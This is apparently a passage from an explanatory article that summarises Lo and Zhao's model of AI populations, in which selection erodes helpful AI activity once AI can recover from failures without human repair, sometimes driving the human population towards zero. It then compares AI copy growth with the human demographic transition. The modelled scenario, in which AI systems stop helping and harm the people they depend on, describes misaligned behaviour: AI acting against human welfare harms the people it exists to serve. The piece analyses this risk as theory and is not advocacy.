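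f = p ÷ c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a) ÷ (2s − 1)

The share can't go below 0 or above 1. The table assumes a failure in 2% of cycles and a 10% cost of helping.

| Humans judge correctly | Lineage's own recovery, relative to human help | Share of helpful activity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
| 100% | One tenth | 10% |
| 100% | One quarter | 0% |
| 95% | None | 15% |
| 95% | One tenth | 4% |
| 85% | None | 0% |

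In this example, helpful behaviour disappears long before AI can recover as well as humans can restore it. It can also disappear without any new technology if the AI population grows while humans' total capacity for repairs stays fixed, because each instance then gets less of that capacity and the value of a rises.

In the model, helpful AI activity raises human population growth, other AI activity lowers it, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. If the AI population can outgrow humans without their help, both populations keep growing when the share of AI activity that is helpful is above a threshold, and the human population eventually falls towards zero when it is below. The threshold is one half if the good and bad effects are equally strong and can increase without limit. The helpful share is only 20% in the table's best case, so humans would survive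 there only if the benefits were more than four times as strong as the harms.

In the model, an AI population that needs people to recover from failures can't drive the human population to zero. If it reduces the human population, fewer people are left to repair it, so failures shrink the AI population and the harm to people lessens.

In intermediate cases, chance affects the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran one set of 1,000 simulations in which human repair capacity rose with the human population and every run started from the same point. Humans survived in 52% of the runs. AI had five failures during the first human generation in one run where humans survived, but only one in a run where they did not. In the latter run, AI numbers rose before humans could increase their repair capacity.

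Much of the contrast arises because AI populations go through many generations in each human generation. In another example, with failures in 5% of cycles, an AI population without human help grows about 1.4-fold per cycle on average, which multiplies it about 40 million times over 50 cycles. A human population growing at today's 0.85% a year increases by about a quarter in the same period.

The model has no limit on chips or power, and it treats developers' decisions as natural selection among inherited behaviours. Selection can be slow even with short generations. Most of the results assume that AI adopts the behaviour selection favours at once. In three test cases, however, it took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close, and developers could retrain their AI systems many times in those centuries.

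Lo and Zhao have not fitted their model to data. They say that the risk of shared failures, the accuracy of human judgement and the effect of AI on human population growth are all hard to estimate, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The model supports the claim that AI is safer for people if it still needs them to repair it, but provides no evidence about how likely AI is to need them.

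### Is this a demographic transition?

The number of useful AI agents rose once models could do enough work, much as the human population rose quickly during the demographic transition once fewer children died.

| Human transition | AI counterpart | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A constraint lifts and growth speeds up | Models become capable and companies buy chips | Yes |
| Deaths fall decades before births | Copies start and stop as work arrives | No |
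| Large young generations keep growth going after families shrink | Chips already ordered keep arriving, and new ones run for years | Partly, for hardware |
| Parents choose fewer children as they grow richer | Owners run fewer copies if extra ones lose money | No |
| Income per person rises | Earnings per copy fall towards running cost | No |
| Growth levels off | Demand, resources or rules set a limit | Possible, but nobody has observed it |

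Human population growth slowed while food was becoming more plentiful, because parents who could have afforded to raise more children chose to have fewer. An AI population that grew until it ran out of power or customers would be more like von Foerster's example of fruit flies in a milk bottle, whose population growth slows as they compete for food.

In Galor and Weil's theory, parents have fewer children and educate each one more. The closest equivalent for AI is a developer's choice to use larger models, running fewer copies with more computation for each. If total computing power and the computing power each copy needs both grow 2.5-fold a year, the number of copies stays constant. But a developer can reverse the choice of a larger model in a day by going back to a smaller one, and a company that needs many cheap workers would have good reason to do so.

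Saturated demand could produce a similar curve without any such choice. Shiller's median forecast by use implies that the number of digital minds multiplies by about 2.2 each year from 2030 to 2035, then grows 17% a year to 2040 and 9% a year to 2045. Growth slows because people have limited time for the companions and assistants that dominate this forecast.

A shortage of power or chips would halt growth only until suppliers caught up or better models needed less of either. Regulation could hold numbers down for longer if the main countries with large data centres enforced it. Any of these limits could also lift suddenly. If a human population returned to having large families, the first additional workers would arrive nearly two decades later, whereas an operator with idle chips could double its number of agents within hours.

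The human population will have grown about 11-fold between 1800 and its projected peak in the 2080s. An AI population growing 2.5-fold a year would match that growth in less than three years.
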